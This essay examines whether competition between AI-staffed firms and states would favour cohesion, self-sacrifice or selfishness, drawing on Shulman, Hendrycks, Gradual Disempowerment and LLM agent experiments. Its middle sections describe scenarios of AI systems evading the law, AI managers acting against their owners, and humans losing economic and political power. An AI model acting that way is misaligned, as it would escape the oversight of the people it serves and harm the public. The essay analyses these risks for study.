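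Competition might favour group agency indirectly, because a group whose council orders its army both to advance and to retreat will probably lose. But it might equally favour obedience to one commander, which would make the group effective in war without giving it any judgments apart from the commander's.

### Whether humans are becoming parts of larger individuals

Several times in the history of life, independent organisms have become parts of a larger one. Single-celled organisms evolved into animals, and some insects evolved to live in colonies with sterile workers. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a debate about whether human society is, or may become, a new level of individuality, which would dominate people much as a body dominates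 its cells.

Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021, and again in *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025), that such a transition is under way. They claim that culture is overtaking genes as the main source of human adaptation, because people can learn a solution much faster than natural selection can produce one. They also claim that culture belongs largely to groups, so the group is gradually replacing the genetic individual as the unit that adapts. *Evolution and sustainability* describes the proposal as a "partial or ongoing" transition in both inheritance and individuality.

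The claim about inheritance is the better supported of the two. People who move to a cold country buy coats rather than adapting genetically over generations, and glasses and surgery let people live well with conditions that would once have been serious handicaps. But dependence on culture does not by itself make a group an individual. A deer's survival may depend more on which valley it lives in than on its genes, but this does not mean that the deer in that valley are becoming a single organism.

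Conflict within human groups is the main difficulty for the claim that these groups have become individuals. Gardner and Grafen regard the end of selection among a group's members as the key step in that transition. In an animal's body, nearly all the cells are genetically identical, and only a few cell lines can contribute to the next generation. Human groups have no equivalent of an insect colony's queen, since most adults can have children of their own, and they compete over mates, land and inheritance. Many leave the community in which they were born, whereas a liver cell cannot leave the body. People also belong to a family, a religion, an employer and a nation at once, and the demands of these groups can conflict.

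Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that early humans came to depend on one another so heavily that they eventually formed egalitarian societies that suppressed competition. This is plausible for food, but sharing reduces differences in success without removing them, as in Bowles's model.

Later history makes the comparison harder, because if egalitarian foragers came closest to forming a single unit, the larger societies that followed, with their richer elites and deeper divisions, moved away from that. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* instead places the decisive change at the adoption of grain farming. It compares this to the fungus farming of ants and termites and argues that it fundamentally changed the individual's position in the group. Supporters of a human transition disagree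 about whether it depended on equality among foragers, began with agriculture or is happening now.

Waring and Wood can answer that a transition in progress should be incomplete, and that cells must also once have competed inside the first animals. This is fair, but it makes their proposal hard to refute unless they specify what should change next. Researchers could usefully measure how much of the variation in people's survival and reproduction lies between societies, and whether that share is rising. A rising share could merely reflect unequal wealth or medical care, so they would also need to show that differences in success within societies were having less influence on which norms and genes spread. Until then, the evidence fits the view that humans are cultural individuals who depend heavily on their groups at least as well as it fits the view that humans are merging into those groups.

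## Competition between organisations staffed by AI

People stay distinct from their groups partly because they raise their own children, can leave their groups, and differ from one another from birth. Software need not have any of these features. If AI systems did the work of firms and states, competition between these organisations might therefore produce groups unlike any it has produced among humans, with members who want nothing for themselves and goals that no person chose. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about which traits competition would favour.

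### Copied workers

Carl Shulman's argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He made a similar argument about intelligent programs in general in a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

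He is thinking of workers who sacrifice themselves by accepting deletion. An employer could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run a new copy from that saved state for each short task and delete it afterwards. If people average 40% of their best pace over a whole day, including sleep, this would let the same computer do two and a half times as much work. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would allow both practices, while workers who wanted to go on existing would resist them.

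Shulman expects competition to spread superorganisms. Employers would make more copies until wages barely covered the rent of computers, and a slightly more productive lineage could then bid up the rent beyond what self-interested emulations could pay. A country that banned superorganisms could soon fall behind, because Shulman thinks economies of emulations might double every few weeks. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. A superorganism might also be more willing to fight a war that would kill 90% of its members, since it could replace them after a victory, whereas self-interested citizens would each face a 90% chance of death.

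Self-sacrifice is easier to explain among copies of an AI than among people. New copies share the same dispositions, so their relatedness is 1, and under Hamilton's rule any sacrifice that benefits the group more than it harms the copy making it can spread. But copies that do different work learn different things, and their goals may diverge. Shulman proposes testing the loyalty of each saved version in staged situations and replacing working copies with fresh ones before their values drift.

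The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on one version of a worker would reduce innovation. Copies that had adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge, and an all-round version would do each job worse than a specialist. He also thought that property and contracts could provide most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation to stop running when it could no longer pay for its computer, without being devoted to a larger whole. Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate a little more easily. He seems right that much of the economic gain does not require shared values, but his point about innovation depends on whether copies can pool what they learn.

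In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a central AI manager that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. In this scenario, the managers are all copies of the chief executive, so none of them pursues private aims at the firm's expense. The firm can copy a successful team a thousand times or use it as the template for a new organisation. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

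Exact duplication of an organisation would answer Pinker's objection that successful kingdoms do not leave copies of themselves. It would also make organised traits easier to pass on. A village that imitates its neighbour's whaling crew has to learn every role correctly, but a firm that copied the software for every role in a team would get the whole arrangement at once.

Patel does not think one firm will necessarily take over the economy, because a firm that plans everything internally can lose track of what customers want. He also expects a wider knowledge gap between AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing. A firm without internal disagreement could therefore still act against its owners' interests.

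### Traits that harm people

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour selfish AI systems, which seem to be the opposite of Shulman's self-sacrificing copies. He considers two firms, one that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and some others, so it will generally do better, and rival firms will copy it. Armed forces face similar pressure. Selection could also act quickly, because new versions of software can appear far faster than new human generations.

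The two arguments are compatible because "selfish" here describes how an AI affects humans, not how it treats its copies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand counts as selfish whatever its motives, even if it is completely loyal to its firm.

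One objection is that people still decide which AI systems to copy. In the title of a 2026 article, Maarten Boudry called evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral". Breeders favour animals that suit them, but this is less reassuring when the breeder is a firm that would profit from an AI that evades the law.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from AI systems to economies and states. They argue that these institutions serve people largely because they need people. Wages account for about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI systems did the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to represent its citizens. Some leaders might try to keep people in important jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose out to leaders who replace people with AI.

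That last step relies on selection between groups. Competition between human groups favours norms that get people to contribute, because a group's strength comes from its members. A state staffed by AI would draw its strength from machines, so competition could instead favour rules that leave people with less income and less say. This could happen without a plot among AI systems, and even if the state was not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. It would, however, require AI to be better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep enough economic value to protect their influence.

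### Whether cohesion needs competition

The table sets out how an organisation staffed by AI might differ from a human group.

| | Human groups | Organisations staffed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Differ genetically and have their own children | May all be copies of one model |
| Conflict between members | Norms and punishment restrain it | Training may remove it in advance |
| Newcomers | Have to learn the group's norms | Start with the same training and instructions as the rest |
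| New groups | Form when a group splits or sends out settlers | May be exact duplicates of a successful organisation |

These differences make competition less important as an explanation of cohesion. In the "normative" version of cultural group selection, competition is needed to favour good norms, because punishment can sustain bad ones too. An AI developer can choose one norm for all members before the organisation starts work. If training succeeds, a thousand copies that follow one set of instructions need no punishment even in a firm without rivals, so they have no second-order free riders. The closest human parallel is the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, which designed its own rules, not the clans of New Guinea. Competition could still affect which organisations grow, what goals they have and how much authority their owners hand over to AI.

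Copies of one model can still have different aims. Ten copies that bid for ten different buyers at an auction are rivals, although they are as alike as ten copies working in one office. Copies that see different evidence can also contradict one another, and if they decide by majority vote, the firm's decisions can be as inconsistent as those of the three elders in the earlier example.

### Selection among individual agents

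Researchers have begun to test parts of these arguments with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model written instructions, called a prompt, and have it act as a player, or agent, in a simple game.

In Vallinder and Hughes's (2024) *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, agents played a game in which they could give resources to others and might later benefit from a reputation for generosity. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Each population consisted of copies of one model and never competed with the others, so the experiment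 does not show whether a more cooperative population would displace a less cooperative one.

Changes like these may come from the way a model rewrites strategies rather than from which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral condition to separate these two causes. In each run, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their prompts, did difficult arithmetic for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

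In both markets, the average agent initially lost a little over 200 units per round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts. In the neutral condition, they replaced two randomly chosen agents per round with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of random survivors' prompts. The agents had no information about the payment rules.

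| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Charging agents for tokens led to agents that used few of them and were nearly always wrong, because this model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. The neutral rise could be due to chance, since there were only ten runs, but final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market that fined errors.

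Competition between firms might similarly change traits that nobody pays for, perhaps including honesty. But the agents Pilgrim and colleagues studied never dealt with one another, and they went bankrupt individually. The study therefore shows that a market can select among prompts, but it doesn't show that competition between groups makes agents cooperate.

### Small groups, large groups and rival teams

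In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made an agent's success depend on its group. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told the assistant either to look after itself or to serve the group. The models wrote strategies in words and turned them into code, which the researchers could run in large groups.

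The assistants met in random groups of 4 or 64 for games of 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the common pot doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the shared resource game, a stock regrew fully if everyone took a modest amount but disappeared for good if everyone took the maximum. Users then sometimes copied another user's choice of model and instruction, and were more likely to copy users who had earned more.

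The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

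Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups sustained cooperation in groups of four in the public goods and shared resource games. If half of all users are group-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of group-minded users, and such a group does very well. A random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of group-minded users.

This is probably only part of the explanation. In random groups of four, FST averages about 0.25, but the public goods game only doubles each contribution, so the threshold is 0.5. Agents that always contributed would therefore decline even in small groups. Many of the group-minded strategies instead contributed only when enough others had done so, which limits their losses among selfish agents. The share of its own contribution that an agent gets back also matters. It is half in a group of four and about 3% in a group of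 64.

The groups broke up after every game, so a successful group could not grow or start another. The agents also could not talk, punish or tell who had contributed, although members of a real organisation usually can. The results still count against the idea that copies cooperate because they are alike. When most GPT-5.4 Mini agents in a group had selfish instructions, the group did almost as badly as possible in the public goods game, even though the same model had written every strategy.

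In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether repeated interaction and group competition support cooperation better together than separately, as they do in Efferson and colleagues' models of human cooperation. Six agents based on the same small model formed two teams of three that lasted for the whole tournament. In each round, two agents chose between a cooperative and a selfish option, which had neutral names. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that agent got nothing and the other got 5.

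In one condition, agents all played one another without teams and were prompted to maximise their own score. In another, they played only the rival team and were prompted to maximise their team's score. In the combined condition, they played both teammates and rivals and were prompted to pursue both goals. The researchers ran each condition five times per model.

| Model | Cooperation, repeated meetings only | Cooperation, rival team only | Cooperation, both |
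|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models fitted the prediction. The third, Cogito, cooperated most when it faced only rivals, but it also answered questions about the game less accurately than the others. In the two models that fitted, most of the increase came from matches between teammates, because cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if not. An agent told to maximise the team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates whether or not rivalry has any further effect.

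Agents also cooperated more in the first round with an unidentified opponent (39% instead of 27% for Qwen3, and 43% instead of 29% for Phi-4). But two of each agent's five opponents in the combined condition were teammates, which gave it a reason to start by cooperating. No team failed or was copied by another, so the experiment measured a flexible response rather than selection, as did many of the human games with a rival group.

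### Where loyalty to a group comes from

Tonini and Galke wrote the team's goal into the prompt. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents become loyal without such an instruction. In most experiments, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and an outsider. They then made separate decisions about how to divide ten points. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

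Earlier studies found that a group label was enough to make agents favour their own group, but those agents lost nothing by giving. When GPT-4.1 mini also had nothing to lose by giving, the label alone gave the agent's own group an advantage of 6.2 points. The advantage fell to 1.8 points when agents could keep the points, and a history of ten rounds together then raised it by 3.8 points.

Chen replaced that history with invented records to find out what agents learned from it. When the records showed each group favouring itself, agents favoured their own group. When the records showed equal treatment, favouritism nearly vanished, and when they showed the agent's group favouring outsiders, all 18 models did the same. GPT-6 Astra almost always divided points equally after real interactions, but gave its own group 5.6 points more after seeing invented records of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5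 was an exception, copying generosity towards outsiders but showing little favouritism towards its own group whatever the records showed.

Groups of copies of one model can therefore develop different norms after different experiences, much as human newcomers adopt local customs. The records do not establish conformist transmission, because the behaviour in them was consistent, which left researchers no majority and minority whose influence they could compare.

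Chen also found that agents lost their attachment to a group after some of its members had mistreated them. On nearly all the OpenAI models, a public reprimand from the rest of the group restored that attachment better than an apology or repayment did. Agents hardly ever accepted a free offer to join a richer group, so wealth alone attracted few members, though many of the weaker models did join when the richer group invited them. The size of the effects depended on the wording of the prompts, especially with weaker models. Because the groups did not compete for survival, the study shows how AI agents might come to share norms but does not test whether competition would spread the useful ones.

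### Cooperation inside firms and restraint between them

Even if competition made AI organisations more cooperative internally, they might not treat one another or the public any better. Suppose that five firms are developing a risky technology. A firm that pauses to make it safer loses 2 in business and reduces the expected harm to each of the five firms by 1. If all five pause, each gains 3, but a firm that pauses alone loses 1. This is a public goods game between firms, and cooperation among the employees of one firm does not change the payoffs.

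More cohesion could make the problem worse. An employee who refuses to work on a dangerous product, or warns the public about it, fails to cooperate with the firm but may help everyone else. A firm whose AI staff never disagree with its goals has no such employee. Similarly, Turkana norms restrain raids on other Turkana but not on other peoples.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, a change Semafor reported under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition suggests the company reasoned that a developer without a lead would fall behind if it paused while its rivals carried on.

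The case fits the example of the five firms, since what Anthropic was prepared to do depended on its competitors' progress. However, a company that only wanted more revenue might have made the same change and given the same reason. The case is also weak evidence about competition between firms staffed by AI, because people made the decision. AI managers trained to protect the firm's position could have reached the same decision faster, but they could also have kept to a pause if their developers had made that a fixed rule. A firm with such a rule might lose business to firms without one.

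Competition between larger groups can sometimes solve this kind of problem. If several alliances of firms competed and those that enforced safety rules suffered fewer disasters, their rules might spread. But for risks that threaten everyone, the relevant group is all of humanity, which has no rival to outcompete or copy. Selection between groups cannot favour restraint at that level, so people or AI systems would have to agree on restraint and enforce it.

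Shulman thought that copied minds might make such agreements easier to enforce. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would be allowed to exchange only short public messages, and the states would regularly return them to a saved version so that they could not carry military secrets home. Both sides would have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the software. Shulman also warned that a government could use equally loyal copies to watch every citizen, either to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

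## What fast copying does to differences between AI organisations

An organisation staffed by AI can copy its rivals' practices as well as its own workers. Copying rivals can spread a successful norm without any organisation failing or taking over another, as when villages imitate a prosperous neighbour. It also makes organisations more alike, so later competition has fewer differences to act on.

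How serious the second effect is depends on what organisations copy. Suppose one of two firms requires its staff to report dangerous faults, and this rule wins it customers. If the other firm copies only the rule, the better norm spreads and the firms can still differ in everything else. If it replaces its whole AI system with its rival's, it also takes on traits that did not contribute to the rival's success. If the two firms exchange staff and data regardless of which does better, both may end up following the rule only half the time.

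### What counts as outside copying

In the earlier calculation, conformity kept groups different only if the outside copying rate (*m*) was small compared with the strength of conformity (*D*). Organisations might enforce uniformity more strictly than villages do, but by the same formula, even at the maximum *D* of 1, the differences disappear once *m* reaches one third. Also at this *D*, an organisation whose rivals all lack its norm loses the norm once *m* exceeds about 11%.

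AI organisations can learn from outsiders in several ways, and *m* means something different for each.

| Source of outside influence | What *m* would measure | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring from rivals | Share of staff who arrive from rivals | Newcomers may adopt the firm's habits |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Share of training examples that the rival's model wrote | A few examples may have a large effect |
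| Using the same base model | Close to 1 for traits that come from the model | Firms add their own training and instructions |
| Imitating published rules | Share of rules that come from rivals | Practice may differ from the published rule |

If 100 of a firm's 1,000 people came from rivals this year, hiring contributes at most 0.1 a year to *m*. If half of those 100 quickly adopt the firm's habits, it contributes about 0.05.

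The formula assumes steady outside influence, so it fits a shared base model, the trained system on which firms build their own products, badly. A firm that restores its agents from a saved version every night keeps nothing they learn from outsiders. But if it switches to a rival's model, it can lose years of accumulated differences in a day. Firms that share a model can still differ in other ways, since Chen's groups of identical agents developed different norms after different experiences.

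### How fast capabilities spread

Most measurements of copying speed concern what models can do. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many tests of ability. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that one leading open model had matched a closed model 3.4 months older, though the best closed model was well ahead of both.

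The lag varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months in cyber capabilities (October 2026). The overall lag was about three months in October 2025. The newer figures cover narrower skills, so they do not show that copying has slowed.

We can estimate *m* from a lag if we assume that followers improve only by copying. Suppose they close a share *m* of the gap each month while the leader improves at a steady pace. The gap settles where the followers gain as much each month as the leader does, which leaves them 1/*m* months behind. A lag of four months then implies an *m* of 0.25 per month, and a lag of seven months implies 0.14. These values are upper limits, because followers may also improve through their own research. If half of their progress comes from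 that research, the true values are half as large, and if they copy nothing, *m* is zero.

Some methods have spread quickly. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But DeepSeek-R1, the first capable open model to reason at length before answering, came only four months after o1-preview, an early model of that kind.

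Leads have also become short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, while the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. If the leader's customer base grows by 10% a month while that of an equally large rival stays the same, the leader's share of their combined customers rises from 50% to 54% in seven weeks and to 76% in a year. Short leads therefore give selection little time to act, whether or not copying causes them. They could also arise because rivals release the results of their own research at different times.

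### How similar the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity between different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. They could not establish the cause because developers keep their training methods secret, but they suggested shared data or training on other models' text.

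Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format and so score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Part of the effect remains, since the answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined metaphors from the original study, and about 90% of these compared time to a river, which people have done since antiquity.

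Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One can use their figures to calculate the share of the variation that lies between models, which is analogous to cultural FST. It ranges from 0.36 to 0.52 and averages 0.44, more than five times the average of 0.08 between neighbouring countries.

FST can be high even when models give very similar answers. Each of these models repeats itself so much that small differences between models make up a large part of the little variation there is. Selection depends on the total amount of variation as well as on FST. With an FST of 0.44 and the payoffs of the worked case, cooperation gains 4.3 percentage points in one generation when half of the population cooperates, but only 0.24 points when 1% does. Metaphors are also a poor guide to norms, and some of the variation between these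 models was in format, because five of them often listed several metaphors instead of giving just one.

Shared mistakes matter more for competition. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The errors of two equally accurate forecasters typically differ about half as much at a correlation of 0.77 as at 0.2. Firms that relied on these models would often fail at the same time, and a failure that affects every firm equally gives none an advantage. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

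Other tasks reveal larger differences. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on 14 scales, and only 32% of the variation in their ratings reflected agreement about the words. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were best predicted by its own unusual ratings on other scales, which suggests lasting differences between models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts, and only 34% of the variation in scores was attributed to the texts, though the rest includes random noise. The games run by Willis and colleagues come closer to measuring norms. When strategies from the same model played only each other, welfare differed substantially between the three developers' models.

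### Whether norms spread as fast

An AI organisation's norms also include rules about who may overrule its agents, which tests the agents must pass and what happens when they fail. Rivals can read these rules if they are published, but may not know whether the organisation follows them.

An announced norm can spread within days. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment. The promise spread without either company losing staff or customers. OpenAI may have wanted to reassure the public or governments, so its pledge does not show that embedded evaluators had made Anthropic more successful.

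It is also too early to infer that the two companies' practices have become alike. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already called independent assessments critical to safety. Yet Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model.

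Companies can also use the same language while acting differently. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the leading companies had all adopted the word "pacing", but that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. At the end of the month, though, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The two companies may have taken similar measures because they faced similar problems, without any copying.

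Employees can carry norms between companies too. By 28 July, 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the list of signatories made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The companies differ too much in size for these counts to show where support was strongest.

### What keeps organisations different

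Secrecy protects differences in training methods and internal rules, but it also makes them hard for researchers to measure. National borders also slow copying. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. American restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China may contribute to this lag. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag and the lag of open-weight models are not independent evidence.

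Borders might preserve differences in norms for longer than differences in capabilities. A Chinese developer that matches an American model's test scores still has to obey Chinese rules about what its model may do. Meanwhile, OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. Firms in different countries could then have equally capable AI systems with different restrictions, or the same open model with different instructions.

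Developers with different goals can also become less alike even if they start with the same technology, as agents did in the two simulated markets that Pilgrim and colleagues studied. But copying reduced variety within each market. In the market that charged for words, descendants of the leading founder made up an average of 93% of the final agents, compared with 32% without selection.

Exact copying inside an organisation helps preserve its traits. Suppose a firm opens ten branches in succession, each modelled on the last, and a norm has a 90% chance of surviving each step. The norm then has a 35% chance of reaching the tenth branch. If software raises the chance at each step to 99.9%, the norm has a 99% chance of reaching it. This makes the norm more heritable, meaning that new parts of the organisation resemble the old ones. But if every firm copies the same model exactly, the copying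 preserves no differences between firms.

### When selection could still act

Competition can change which organisations grow if copying is accurate within them and slow between them. The table below illustrates this with two groups of firms of equal size. One group starts with a norm that makes it grow 2% faster per month. Every month, each group copies a share *m* of its habits from the other, regardless of success, so the growth advantage shrinks as the groups become more alike.

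| Outside copying rate (*m*) per month | Time for the difference to halve | Final market share of the group that started with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 months | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7 months | 55% |
| 0.25 | 1 month | 51% |

The last row uses the maximum copying rate that a four-month lag implies for capabilities. If norms spread that fast, the difference between the groups would disappear before competition much affected which firms grew. If only the less successful group copied the other at this rate, market shares would still hardly change, but both groups would end up with the better norm. Rapid copying can therefore replace growth and bankruptcy as a route for cultural group selection, provided firms can tell which norms caused a rival's success.

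Conditions favour selection most when norms are copied accurately within organisations and organisations occasionally and selectively copy single norms from each other. Some organisations would also have to keep trying new norms, since exact copying produces none. Conditions favour selection least when every organisation runs the same model under similar instructions and receives each update on the same day.

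The available studies do not show which combination is closer to reality, because they compare models instead of organisations. Researchers would need to test agents with the instructions and permissions that each organisation gives them, and repeat the tests as the organisations change. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment (2026)* describes a way to separate real differences from noise by putting each question to a model in 30 wordings, repeating one wording with ten random seeds, and comparing the resulting variation with the spread between models. Researchers could use a similar method to estimate FST between organisations, with questions such as whether an agent reports a colleague's misconduct.

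Estimating *m* would require records of staff moves, base model changes and training data that came from rivals. Companies keep most of these records private. Researchers would also have to follow organisations long enough to see whether those with a particular norm grew, failed or attracted imitators. Without that information, they could not tell whether even a large and lasting difference in norms was connected with success.
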